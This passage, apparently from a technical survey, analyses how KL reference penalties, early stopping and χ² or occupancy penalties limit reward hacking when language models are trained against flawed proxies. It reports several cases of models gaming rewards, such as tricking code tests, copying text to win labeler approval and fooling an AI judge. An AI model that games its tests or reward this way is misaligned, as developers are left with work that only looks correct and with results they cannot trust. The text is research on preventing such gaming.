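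Suppose a reference model asked to write code solves a task honestly 20% of the time, tricks the tests 5% of the time and fails the other 75%. Honest solutions and tricks both receive a reward of 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy solves the task honestly 38% of the time and tricks the tests 9.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, it almost never fails, and it is honest 80% of the time and tricks the tests 20% of the time. The ratio of honest solutions to tricks is 4 to 1 at every β. A larger β keeps tricks closer to their original 5%, but it reduces honest solutions by the same factor. No value of β brings tricks below 5%, which is possible only by changing the reward or the reference.

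The summarization experiments by Ziegler and colleagues show that training can amplify a habit the reference model already has, even with the penalty in place. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences from the source text. Copies are usually accurate, and the human labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. After training, 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% of those in summaries of news articles were copies. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers took this as a sign that some labelers were checking for copying as a shortcut. Part of the gain was real, since the share of accurate summaries rose from 6 in 30 to 26 in 30 for Reddit posts and to 29 in 30 for news, but the penalty could not separate that part from the rest.

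#### Responses the reference never produces

If π_ref(y|x) is zero, π*(y|x) is also zero, whatever the reward. This rules out every response the reference never produces, including both exploits and good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the opposite KL direction, the optimum can include such responses if they earn a higher reward than any the reference does produce.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "absent" means too rare to find. A run that scores 307,000 responses would almost certainly not sample a 1-in-a-trillion exploit from the reference. It could still reach the exploit through intermediate behaviors that earn some reward themselves.

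### Comparison with a per-step limit

A reference penalty determines where training ends up, whereas a per-step limit only affects how fast it gets there. If an exploit has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward lead of 3β, where β is the penalty coefficient, its probability under the reference penalty settles at about 2%, however long the run. With only PPO's clipping, that probability can keep growing until the exploit dominates, even if its reward lead is small.

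The difference comes entirely from which policy the penalty measures divergence from. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) analyzes what happens when developers repeatedly replace the reference with the latest policy and re-solve the problem. After k rounds, the optimum is the original reference tilted by exp(k·r/β), the same as one round with the coefficient β/k. An exploit with a reward lead of 1β has a probability of 0.27% after the first round, 2% after three, 52% after seven and 96% after ten. A per-step KL penalty resets its reference this way at every update, so the effective β shrinks toward zero as training continues.

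*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for verifiers that make mistakes. In its mathematical model of training, if there is no reference penalty, the share of bad responses goes to either 0 or 1, depending on the verifier's errors. With any β above zero, the share settles at a single stable value in between. That value can be arbitrarily close to 1 if β is small enough, so training can stabilize with almost all responses bad.

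Reference penalties and clipping can be used together. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward, then optimized the result with PPO, which uses clipping to restrain each update.

### The case for staying close, and the objection

The main argument for the penalty is that a learned proxy is most accurate near its training data. If people compared responses written by the reference policy, the reward model was trained on little other text. As the policy moves away from the reference, the reward model has to extrapolate, and optimization favors responses that the reward model overrates.

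This argument is strongest for a reward model fitted to the reference's own outputs and weaker for proxies that were not, such as a test suite or an AI judge. Such a proxy may still be more reliable on ordinary responses, depending on how common its errors are among them. A later section covers the formal conditions.

Staying close to the reference model can also be useful for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a model's loss of skill on earlier tasks closely followed its KL divergence from the initial model.

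One objection to the penalty is that it shrinks the search region without repairing the proxy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such safeguards can be useful but suppress potentially valuable improvement and obscure the question of what to optimize. The odds equation supports their argument. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and the proxy scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy assigns the worse one a higher probability, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *GARDO*. Raising β reduces the difference in probability but never reverses it.

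In an extreme case from Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, but the training still held the policy close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the model from optimizing the wrong reward.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to repair the proxy itself by collecting new human comparisons of the policy's outputs during training and refitting the reward model to them. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries about two thirds of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model fitted only to the original model's outputs. The new comparisons made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks.

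### The cost of the penalty

The penalty depends only on how far a response's probability has moved. If the reference gives a correct but unusual diagnosis once in 1,000 answers, that diagnosis needs the same 6.9β lead as an equally rare exploit. He et al. make this point about image generators, where the reference is usually worse than the model the designers want. They argue that only samples with a misleading proxy reward need a penalty, and that penalizing every sample slows learning. In a small simulation with several separate regions of high reward, a large β kept the policy from increasing its reward, and a small β let it collapse onto too few of those regions.

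Applying the penalty selectively can give the policy more room to explore. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights each token's penalty by how certain the pretrained model was at that point, so the penalty is weaker where the model was unsure. This outperformed the uniform penalty on addition problems, but it does not help where the pretrained model is confidently wrong.

Real training also only approximates the theoretical optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues' policies were well short of the optimum after 2 million samples, though more training closed most of the gap. Some networks may be unable to represent the optimum at all. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that, in that case, a small β favors whichever reachable policy has the most responses accepted, even if it is narrow and far from the reference.

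A larger β may not preserve variety either. In the experiments in *ARMOR* (2026), raising β sharply reduced KL(trained‖reference), the quantity in the penalty, but KL(reference‖trained) fell much more slowly. The policy stayed near text that is likely under the reference but dropped some of the reference's reasoning paths. *ARMOR* attributes this to the direction of the KL in the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues think the direction matters less than β and the gaps between rewards, because a flexible enough model can match its target with either direction.

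Some developers have dropped the penalty because they decided that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a large open-weight model, removed it to speed up improvement. For TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

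## Early stopping and its equivalence to a penalty

Developers can keep a policy close to the reference without a penalty by stopping training soon enough. For an idealized training algorithm, early stopping and a reference penalty produce exactly the same policies, and each stopping time matches one value of the penalty coefficient β. Real training departs from this ideal, sometimes by a lot, depending on how the optimizer updates the policy.

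### The derivation

Suppose that each update exactly solves a small penalized problem, in which the penalty measures divergence from the current policy π_t. The next policy is the π that maximizes

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − (1/η) · KL( π ‖ π_t )

where η (eta) is the step size. This is the objective from the previous section with π_t as the reference and 1/η as the coefficient, so its solution has the same form. Each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales:

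π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp( η · r(x, y) )

If the run starts at the reference, these factors accumulate, as they do over repeated resets of the reference. After T updates,

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( ηT · r(x, y) )

The optimum under a reference penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The two policies are identical when

β = 1 / (ηT)

The final policy depends only on the product ηT of step size and number of steps, so 3 steps of size 0.5 lead to the same policy as 300 steps of size 0.005. Without early stopping, the policy eventually approaches the unpenalized optimum, even if the steps are small.

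*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds how quickly training approaches the maximum reward. After T exact updates, the expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most log(C)/(ηT), where C is the average number of samples the reference needs to produce a top-scoring response. If the reference produces one in every 100 samples, the shortfall is at most about 0.1 once ηT reaches 46. If the top-scoring response is an exploit, the bound guarantees that training reaches it.

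Optimization theorists call this update mirror descent. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that some researchers call it "exact TRPO", and *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that PPO with a per-step KL penalty approximates it. The idealized update is therefore a reasonable starting point for thinking about the algorithms developers use.

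### A worked example

Consider a prompt with three possible responses. The reference gives a sound answer 30% of the time, a weak answer 69% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. With η = 0.5, the exact updates produce these policies:

| Step | Matching β | Sound | Weak | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL from reference, nats |
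|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 52% | 44% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 60% | 31% | 9% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 64% | 20% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 56% | 6% | 38% | 1.31 | 0.19 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 35% | 1% | 64% | 1.62 | −0.29 | 2.64 |

Stopping at step 3 gives the highest true reward in the table. Training to convergence with β = 2/3 gives the same policy. Stopping at step 8 is as bad as choosing β = 0.25, and both leave the policy worse than the reference.

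The true reward rises at first because sound answers replace weak ones. Each step also multiplies the odds of the exploit against a sound answer by 1.65, but the exploit starts out so rare that this has little effect until about step 3. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a standard identity that locates the turning point. As ηT increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward under the current policy. In the example, this covariance is 0.19 at the reference, 0.02 at step 3 and −0.14 at step 4.

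The same identity explains why the proxy reward does not reveal the turning point. Its rate of change equals its variance, which is never negative. From step 2 to step 6 it rises by 0.17 or 0.18 at every step, so a developer who watches only the proxy reward sees steady progress through the turning point and well past it.

A reward model can give a rare response an inflated score simply by fitting noisy comparisons too closely. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyzes a case in which people compare the best response with a second one 1,000 times but with a third only once. Because human choices are noisy, the third response has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison, although its true reward is lower. If it wins, a reward model that fits the data perfectly scores it infinitely far above the best one. Training the reward model for less time limits this error, so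 early stopping is also useful in the stage before reinforcement learning. The paper cites earlier work in which a reward model's error on held-out comparisons began to rise after a single pass through the data.

Developers can also combine a penalty with a stopping time. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives the exact update when the objective contains both a reference penalty and a per-step one:

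π_{t+1} ∝ π_ref^{βη} · π_t^{1−βη} · exp( ηr )

Every update pulls the policy part of the way back to the reference. In the example with β = 0.25, the policy moves through the same sequence of mixtures as before, but more slowly, and settles at the mixture in the last row of the table. A penalty this weak still needs a stopping time, because the true reward is 0.51 at step 4 of the penalized run and falls to −0.29 if the run continues.

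### Where the equivalence fails

#### Approximate optimizers

The derivation assumes that every response with the same reward grows by the same factor, however rare it is. With ordinary gradient updates, growth also depends on how probable the response already is. Suppose the algorithm stores one adjustable score, or logit, for each of the three responses and follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward. Each logit moves at a rate of π(y) · (r(y) − J), where J is the current average reward. The sound answer's logit starts rising at a rate of 0.204 and the exploit's at 0.017, although the exploit earns twice the reward.

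With very small steps, the policy comes to produce almost only sound answers. The exploit's share drops to about 0.4%, and the true reward climbs to about 0.98 before the exploit slowly takes over. No value of β produces the policy at that peak, because the share of sound answers in the penalized optimum never exceeds 64%. Both paths start at the same reference and end with only the exploit, but the highest true reward on the small-step path is nearly twice the highest on the penalty path.

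The gradient gives little weight to rare responses, which happens to help here. If the rare response were an excellent answer and the common one an exploit, this low weight would entrench the exploit. Huang and colleagues study this effect when the reward is correct and call it *coverage collapse*. They construct a problem in which the reference gives the best response at least one time in six. Gradient ascent first makes that response extremely unlikely while the average reward keeps rising, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. The failure occurs even without sampling noise, and a KL penalty toward the reference does not remove it.

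They also calculate how accurate approximate updates must be to keep the guarantees of exact ones. With C = 6 and 10 updates, it is enough for each new policy to be within about 0.000008 nats of the exact solution. The final reward then obeys nearly the same bound as with exact updates, and for at least 72% of prompts the policy always produces top-scoring responses at least half as often as the reference did. This accuracy is sufficient even in the worst case. Looser updates may do well on ordinary problems, but they give no assurance that a run with a given ηT resembles the optimum for the matching β.

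#### Sampling noise

Exact updates change the probability of every response, but real updates use only the responses in the batch, which may not include a rare exploit. Runs that differ only in random seed can therefore first sample the exploit at different steps, so a stopping time that was safe for one seed may be too late for another.

#### Shared parameters

With exact updates, each prompt's distribution changes independently of the others, and it doesn't change at all if every response to that prompt earns the same reward. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt also changes the distributions for others, and no single β describes the result for all of them. Early stopping limits this side effect only by giving it less time to build up, while a reference penalty penalizes the resulting divergence. The section on programmatic verifiers discusses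 this kind of drift further.

#### Penalties that change the path

The combined update above stays on the original path because the penalty uses the same KL divergence as the updates. A χ² penalty, or one that weights some tokens more than others, has optima that are not of the form π_ref · exp(r/β), so stopping an unpenalized run early cannot reproduce them.

Despite these gaps, Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the choice between an explicit penalty and a stopping rule matters little in practice. They treat stopping at a KL threshold as implicit regularization, and they cite Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as early stopping. They do not believe the penalty's exact Bayesian interpretation carries over to early stopping. They also note that penalized policies earned more proxy reward than early-stopped policies at the same KL, so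 the two methods must have produced different policies.

### A geometric account of the downturn

The worked example involves a single choice. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward starts to fall for agents that make many choices in a row. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

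Their account treats a policy's occupancy measure as a vector with one entry for each action in each state. The policy's return is the dot product of this vector and the reward vector. The achievable occupancy vectors form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Training on the proxy moves the policy's occupancy vector through this polytope in the direction of the proxy's reward vector.

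Suppose the proxy and true reward vectors are less than 90 degrees apart and the policy starts inside the solid. Steepest ascent first moves along the proxy vector, so the true reward also rises. When the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward vector, in which case the true reward falls. Each turn increases the angle between the path and the proxy vector, so a fall becomes more likely as training continues.

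#### The stopping rule

Suppose developers know that the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors is at most θ (theta), and let φ (phi) be the angle between the current step and the proxy vector. In the worst case the true reward vector leans away from the step, at an angle of φ + θ. The step can lower the true reward only if this sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, and developers can measure it. The rule is to stop at the first step for which

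( J(π_{i+1}) − J(π_i) ) / ‖μ_{i+1} − μ_i‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R‖

where J is the proxy return, μ_i is the occupancy measure of policy π_i, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after discarding any part that no change of policy can affect. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.) With θ = 10°, training continues until the gain per unit of distance falls to 17% of its maximum. With θ = 30° it stops at 50%, and with θ = 60° at 87%.

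If the gain per unit of distance shrinks throughout the run, as it does under steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. If the gain sometimes rises again, the rule may stop at a poor point but still prevents a fall in true reward. If the angle is set too small, this protection is lost, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

The rule has a counterpart for KL. On the exact path described earlier, each extra nat of divergence adds about 1/(ηT) to the proxy reward. Stopping when the gain per nat falls below some value is therefore equivalent to setting the KL penalty coefficient β to that value.

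#### The tests

Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small environments they could solve exactly: grid worlds, a grid with a cliff to avoid, random environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimized each proxy at 27 levels of pressure.

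One of their two methods varied the pressure by adding a bonus for random behavior to the reward and shrinking the bonus at each level. Apart from a constant, this bonus equals a KL penalty measured from the uniformly random policy, so "stopping" here meant choosing a penalty coefficient.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how the rewards were generated and is not an estimate of how often this happens in language-model training. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but stopping early also lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

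The rule can leave the agent with less true reward than unrestricted training because it guards against every reward function within the angle θ. It stops as soon as reward under one of them would start to fall, when reward under most of the others would still rise. Karwowski and colleagues accept this loss and recommend the rule where avoiding a fall is essential. They also describe an alternative that searches all policies instead of only those on one training path. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the part of the occupancy vector perpendicular to the proxy's reward vector. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty involves no reference policy.

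#### Limits for language models

Applying the rule to a language model would be hard. The occupancy vector has an entry for every possible response, and sampling gives only a rough estimate of distances between such vectors. The angle is also unknown, although Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from a limited number of expert judgments.

The angle also ignores how likely each response is under the reference. In the three-response example, the two reward vectors are 120 degrees apart, and steepest ascent lowers the true reward from the start because it adds probability to the exploit as fast as it removes it from weak answers. The exact updates raised the true reward for three steps because they multiply probabilities and the exploit began at 1%. For a policy that starts from a good reference, the covariance under that policy is a better guide than the angle.

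### Signals for stopping in practice

Since the proxy curve doesn't reveal the turning point, developers need another signal.

A *KL budget* ends the run when divergence from the reference reaches a chosen limit. Unlike a fixed number of steps, a budget gives the same policy when the scale of the reward changes. If the proxy scores in the example were doubled, stopping at step 3 would give the policy that the original run reached at step 6, with a true reward of 0.19 instead of 0.51. But KL measures only how far the policy has moved, so developers have to choose the budget using earlier runs in which they had a better measure of quality.

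A *held-out judge*, such as the gold judge that Yang and colleagues ran every 20 steps, measures quality more directly. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) automate this for shared computing clusters by ending a run after two consecutive declines in a held-out score and keeping the best checkpoint. They compared this rule with two simpler ones in a simulation in which 60% of the training runs based on human feedback peaked and then declined, while the rest kept improving.

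| Stopping rule | Declining runs it stopped | Healthy runs it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines in the held-out score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point, halfway or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Plateau in the training loss | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The training loss was a poor signal because it leveled off at about the same point in both kinds of run. These numbers overstate how well the winning rule works, since Zhang and colleagues generated the declining curves with the shape it detects. The sensitivity tests are more useful. Stopping after one decline ended 127 of the 200 simulated jobs, stopping after two ended 93, and stopping after four ended almost none. The simulation evaluated each job after every 15% of its training, so a run that peaked 55% of the way through had only about three evaluations left. Evaluating every 5% saved 24% of the planned computation, and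 evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%.

*Human checks* are the most direct signal, but small ones are too noisy to catch a gradual decline. With 200 comparisons, a measured win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 55% could easily be chance. Detecting such a fall reliably takes roughly 1,500 comparisons at each checkpoint. Human reviewers are more useful for spotting new patterns in samples, such as a formatting trick that has spread through the answers, and for checking whether a problem flagged by an automatic judge is real.

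Some signals come from the training process itself and take far fewer resources to obtain. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with a compressed internal representation that is meant to keep only what matters for human preferences. They record where the original model's responses fall in that representation, then flag any new response so far from them that such a distance would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They treat a rising share of flagged responses as a sign of exploitation and propose using it to trigger early stopping. In their experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy did not. The signal measures how unfamiliar a response is, so it could also flag a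 good response of an entirely new kind.

The size of the gradient could also serve as a stopping signal. In one run in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool an AI judge on grade-school math problems, even though the judge could see the correct answers. The gradient grew sharply as the true reward collapsed. The paper uses this link to design a regularizer, not a stopping rule. A signal that appears only as the collapse begins would leave little time to stop training.

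Developers can also let a run finish and choose a checkpoint afterward. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, periodically evaluates checkpoints on validation tasks and keeps the one with the highest success rate. It does the same for every competing method, so a method that deteriorates late in training is still judged by its best checkpoint. It reports final results on separate benchmarks, which matters because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Letting the run finish wastes computation but avoids stopping at a temporary dip. However, if the validation tasks use the same kind of verifier as the training tasks, an exploit raises the validation score too, and the procedure may select the checkpoint that exploits the verifier most.

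### Early stopping at DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) describes shortening training on a learned reward to limit exploitation. The last stage of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1 lasted 1,700 steps and used rule-based rewards, such as checks of mathematical answers and tests for code, from the start. The developers added general instructions and the reward models for helpfulness and safety only for the final 400 steps, because they had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

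Their evidence is a run in which the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined. Codeforces served as a held-out measure because the reward model did not score it. The decline may not be entirely due to exploitation, though. The reward model's training data contained no reasoning questions, so the policy could have become more helpful in conversation while losing some of its programming skill. A human evaluation of helpfulness over the same run would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include one. It also does not explain how the developers chose 400 steps.

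The developers trained for much longer on rewards they trusted. R1-Zero, a sister model trained only on rule-based rewards, ran for 10,400 steps, and the developers kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because such models are prone to exploitation in large-scale training. The reference penalty probably did little to protect R1 in the final 400 steps. Its coefficient was 0.001 in the preceding reinforcement learning stage, and the last stage kept most of the same settings. Even a small error in the reward model could outweigh a penalty that weak, so the main limit on how far the policy could move was the length of the phase.

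## When closeness to the reference protects the true reward

The usual argument for a reference penalty is that the proxy is most accurate near the reference policy. Turning this into a guarantee requires specifying how accurate the proxy is and choosing a measure of closeness that limits its errors. Researchers have proved such guarantees for χ² divergence, but the main results for KL, which developers use far more often, show how the protection can fail.

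### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated, with correlation r, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy can be very wrong about behavior that is rare under the reference policy. They argue that this roughly describes how designers choose proxies. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the highway's on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move faster while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

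The guarantee comes from splitting the proxy into two parts. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference, and call the results Z (true) and Z̃ (proxy). Then

Z̃ = r · Z + E

where E is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Its variance under the reference is 1 − r². Averaging over the states and actions that a new policy visits gives

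proxy gain = r · true gain + gain in E

The gain in E is what the policy gets from the proxy's errors. It equals the sum of (μ_π − μ_ref) · E over all states and actions, where μ is the occupancy measure. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the standard deviation of E times the square root of the χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives the theorem:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref) )

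The true reward therefore improves whenever the proxy gain, in standard deviations, exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.31 at r = 0.95, 0.6 at r = 0.8, and 0.95 at r = 0.3. The theorem also requires that the new policy never does anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

A worse proxy gives a weaker guarantee despite the factor of 1/r, because the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ². The guaranteed true gain is therefore at most 0.5 · √χ² when r = 0.8 and at most 0.15 · √χ² when r = 0.3.

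The three-response example from the section on early stopping illustrates the bound. Under its reference policy, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.81, so the factor is 0.59. All figures in the table are in standard deviations.

| Step | Proxy gain | Proxy gain required | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
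| 4 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 2.03 | 2.22 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| 8 | 2.67 | 3.72 | −1.30 | −1.21 |

The policy passes the test through step 5 and fails it at step 6, when it also becomes worse than the reference. The bound is unusually tight here because the example has only three responses, so the proxy's errors can vary in only a few ways.

Whether a policy passes depends on how much proxy reward it gains per unit of distance from the reference, not on closeness alone. If a policy fails, a mixture that follows it half the time and the reference otherwise also fails, because both sides of the inequality halve. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has the same form but uses a different measure of distance. Closeness does limit the damage, since the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that the true reward cannot fall by more than √χ² standard deviations,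 however bad the proxy is.

#### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem covers only short distances from the reference by the standards of language-model training. The χ² divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so it grows at least exponentially with KL. Suppose proxy scores follow a normal distribution under the reference, and the policy is the optimum under a KL penalty. The policy then passes the test only up to about 0.9 nats with r = 0.8, and up to about 2.8 nats even with r = 0.99. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for positive sentiment, χ² is at least 22,000, so with r = 0.8 the policy would have to raise the proxy score by at least 89 standard deviations to pass. A policy that far from the reference may still be better than it, but this theorem cannot show that.

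The test can also miss improvements close to the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy raises both rewards but no policy passes the test.

### Comparing actions and comparing occupancy

The theorem uses the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, whereas the standard penalty compares how the two policies choose actions in each state. For agents that act many times, this difference can determine whether staying close to the reference protects the true reward.

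Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no action penalty from a broad family, which includes both KL and χ², can offer a general guarantee. However steeply the penalty rises, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective and lowers the true reward. In their construction, an agent starts in a good state and can slip at any step into a bad state, which it can never leave. The proxy reverses the values of these two states but is right about enough others to keep r positive. If the reference slips 1% of the time and the trained policy 2%, their choices in the good state differ by only 0.004 nats per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the good state's share of the time spent in these two states falls from a half to a third.

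A language model that writes a single reply does not have this problem, even if every token counts as a separate action. Each text can arise in only one way, and nothing random happens between tokens, so the KL between occupancy measures equals the sum of the KLs at each token. This equality does not hold for agents whose tools or users respond unpredictably.

#### Tests in four settings

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures directly for a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues compare them by training a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference's. Its output estimates the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures, and the algorithm converts that estimate into a penalty on each reward. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

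Besides the traffic simulator, the experiments included a pandemic simulator and the diabetes simulator described earlier. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy omits the political cost. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy emphasizes the price of insulin. The language-model test used a small reward model as the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

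| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL between occupancy measures | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| χ² between occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
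| True reward (ideal case) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed from optimizing the proxy alone. In the glucose task, action penalties did no more than that, while occupancy penalties achieved more than 80% of the improvement available from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best result was −10.24, only about a fifth of the possible improvement, and it came from a variant that compared how often each policy visits each state, ignoring actions.

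The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. With occupancy measures, the two perform similarly, and the best pandemic result used KL. In the language-model test, χ² scored 0.13 higher, but the KL result had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. χ² did work over a wider range of coefficients. This matters because the table shows each method at the coefficient that gave the best true reward, and a developer who cannot see the true reward would have to guess which coefficient to use.

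#### Optimizing for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask what the best policy would be if the true reward could be any function that correlates with the proxy at r. They solve for the worst such function and train the policy against it. With G as the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain is

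r · G − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − G² )

Squaring both terms shows that the new bound is positive under the same condition as before, G > √(1 − r²) · √χ². It therefore certifies the same policies but estimates their gain more accurately. In the three-response example, it equals the true gain at every step. It also ranks policies differently, so training on it leads to a different policy.

In their experiments, the original version of ORPO gave the discriminator only a few updates per round of training, so its estimates were poor where they mattered most, and the policy kept visiting states that the reference never visits. Training the discriminator more thoroughly, with no other change, reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case reward.

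Liu and colleagues report that their method earns a higher worst-case reward than ORPO in every environment, with comparable true rewards. Part of that advantage is expected because their method directly optimizes the worst-case reward. They also ran a more independent test, using 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. Their policies earned higher average rewards than ORPO's in the traffic and pandemic simulators, with less variation.

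The guarantee's weak point is that it holds only if the real correlation between the proxy and the true reward is at least as high as the assumed value, r. The researchers trained with several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. But tuning r doesn't change the real correlation, which is a property of the proxy. Developers could estimate that correlation by having people score a sample of the reference's behavior.

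### Why KL is weak against rare, overrated responses

A reward model's errors are often largest on rare responses, and a KL penalty restrains those responses least. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compare the KL penalty with one that subtracts β · (KL + ½χ²) from the reward. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy under KL can multiply a response's reference probability by up to exp(R/β). With χ² added, the largest multiple is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

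Consider two prompts. On the first, the proxy scores an exploit 1 point above every other response, and the reference produces that exploit 0.1% of the time. On the second, the proxy scores a good answer 1 point above every other response, and the reference produces that answer 30% of the time. The optimal policies are as follows.

| Penalty | Exploit, from 0.1% | Good answer, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
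| KL, β = 0.1 | 96% | 99.99% |
| KL, β = 0.46 | 0.9% | 79% |
| KL and χ², β = 0.1 | 0.9% | 99.7% |

A KL penalty strong enough to keep the exploit rare also limits how often the model gives the good answer. Adding a χ² penalty keeps the exploit rare while barely limiting the good answer. However, an excellent answer that the reference gives once in 1,000 times would also stay at 0.9%.

Huang and colleagues give an example of the harm caused by having too little data on rare responses. Half the time, the reference model gives a decent answer worth 0.5. It gives each of two unusual answers 0.05% of the time, one worth 1 and the other worth nothing, and otherwise gives a poor answer. There is about a 14% chance that neither unusual answer appears in 1,000 comparisons, in which case the reward model may wrongly favor the worthless one. If it does, the KL-penalized optimum at β = 0.072 gives the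 worthless answer about half the time, and smaller values of β make this worse. With χ² added, the policy gives that answer less than 1% of the time even at β = 0.03. A larger β would make the KL penalty work in this example, but they also construct a harder problem in which no β gives it a comparable guarantee.

#### The guarantee for χ² preference optimization

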